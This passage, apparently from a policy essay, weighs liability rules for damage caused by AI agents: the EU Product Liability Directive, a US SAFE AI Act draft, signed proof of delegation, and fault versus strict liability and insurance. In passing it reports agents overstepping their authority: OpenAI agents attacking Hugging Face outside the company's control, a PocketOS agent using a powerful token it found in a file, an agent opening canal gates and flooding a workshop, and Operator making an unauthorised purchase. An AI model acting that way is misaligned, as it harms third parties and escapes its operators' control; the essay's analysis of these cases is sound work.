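European law is about to make such direct claims easier for private individuals. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for certain kinds of damage caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Haykel notes that American courts, by contrast, have usually treated standalone software as a service, outside the rules on defective products.

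Several of the directive's rules suit AI agents. A developer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the software through updates. Businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they cannot use a contract to exclude the victim's claim. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

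Yet the directive would not have helped PocketOS, because it compensates only natural persons, not companies. It covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the data isn't used for professional purposes. A photographer who trades under their own name is a natural person, but could not claim for deleted wedding pictures taken for clients. According to the directive's introductory text, even partly professional use of the data rules out a claim.

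The rule for physical property is slightly less strict, because it excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. The carpenter could claim for a family car parked in the workshop, but not for the timber. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as an unwanted sponsorship. It doesn't cover free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a commercial activity, which may rule out some versions of OpenClaw.

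These victims can still sue under national rules on negligence or contract. But some of the most common losses from AI agents are business losses, and a business that reads headlines about strict liability for software in Europe could easily overestimate its protection. The directive also contains little about deployers. Connecting the agent to a canal would not in itself make the farm-services company a manufacturer, though substantially modifying the software might.

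### The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act draft

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Hugging Face seems to be the kind of victim the clause is meant to cover. It had no contract with OpenAI for the test, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack it. The rental firms in the PocketOS case would also have a plausible claim, since they had no part in using the agent. PocketOS would have a much weaker claim because it was the customer using the agent.

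Such a clause would spare the carpenter a long argument about who gave the agent its login. But if developers always paid all the damages, farm-services companies would have less reason to spend $200 on a narrower login. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by letting the developer pay the victim first and then recover a share from a careless deployer. Joint and several liability works roughly this way when everyone can pay.

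### Who granted what, and when

Under any of these rules, someone has to prove the facts. In the canal case, a good record would show when the farm-services company issued the login, which gates it opened, what the farmer asked for, when the alerts arrived and what command the agent sent. Small differences in that record could greatly change how much each party owes. If the farmer had written "use any gate you can reach", the farmer's 10% would surely rise. If the company had requested a login for two gates and the canal's software had ignored the limit, most of the company's 40% should probably move to the canal company.

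Yao wants courts to rely on the agent's log and would also make logging part of the developer's duty of care. But a log of the agent's steps isn't enough on its own, because it might show that the agent used a login without showing who issued it or whether that person had read the manual.

The defendant usually has the records. After the July break-in, METR arranged an outside investigation, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days with the company's agreement (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Few victims could arrange such access. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

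Even who noticed the attack first is disputed. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified the company. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. The logs could show who noticed first, which bears on how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

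Some victims don't know whom to sue. Scott Shambaugh learned something about the operator behind MJ Rathbun only because that person chose to come forward, anonymously. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical remedy. Each agent would have its own digital identity, and a cryptographic record would tie its actions to a human owner who had authorised it for a limited time and could not later deny doing so. Canal software that required such a record with every command could refuse an agent whose authority had expired or did not cover the gate it was trying to operate.

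Signed proof of delegation would help most with people who hide or lie. It would help less with honest mistakes, because a valid signature proves that someone granted the access, not that they understood it. Ramil and colleagues also exclude stolen employee credentials from their design's scope. An agent that finds a powerful token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, could still use it on any system that accepts the token without proof of delegation. Requiring every agent to name its owner would also disadvantage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who uses an agent to publish.

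Zhang and Xu propose that platforms accept agents that meet certain conditions, such as explicit authorisation from the user, a way to revoke it and records that others can audit. Platforms could reject agents that didn't meet them, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep good records before anyone sued them.

### Fault, strict liability and insurance

The best argument for rules based on fault is that several people can usually prevent the same accident. Comparative fault gives the farmer a reason to read alerts, the farm-services company a reason to check logins and the canal company a reason to restrict them. If the law always held the same one liable, the others would have less reason to take care. Fault-based rules also spare people who were careful. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has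 in computer security.

The case for strict liability begins with the expense of proving fault at trial. To win $100,000, the carpenter may have to hire experts, obtain four sets of records and argue about what a careful company does with software that is a few months old. Many people would give up or accept a poor settlement. Under strict liability, the carpenter would need to prove only that the agent caused the flood. The businesses, which have the logs and lawyers, could argue about fault among themselves afterwards. This seems the stronger argument when strangers are physically harmed, but it is less persuasive for disputes between businesses that could have settled the risk in a contract.

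Neither approach suits very small losses. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his authorisation. Fowler had logged it into his grocery account, and OpenAI's safeguard against unapproved purchases had failed. A court could divide the loss between Fowler and OpenAI, but hiring a lawyer to seek this would cost more than $31.43. Haykel points out that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases.

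For such cases, Haykel discusses no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without anyone having to prove who was careless. He also considers giving developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept measures such as outside audits. Audits may catch problems before anyone gets hurt, but immunity on its own would leave the carpenter with $100,000 of ruined timber and nobody to sue. Immunity would be easier to defend if there were also a compensation fund, with developers contributing more if their agents caused more harm.

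Strict liability doesn't help a victim if the liable company is bankrupt, so legislators might also make insurance compulsory. But many businesses may run the same model, so one faulty update could cause thousands of accidents in a week, which might bankrupt an insurer that can pay for a few floods a year. Requiring insurance for every agent would also price out people who only want help with their email. Legislators could instead require it only of businesses that connect agents to things that can injure strangers or damage their property. If the farm-services company had needed $100,000 of cover before connecting an agent to the canal, the carpenter would have received the full sum even under several liability, and an insurer might have asked which gates the agent's login could open.
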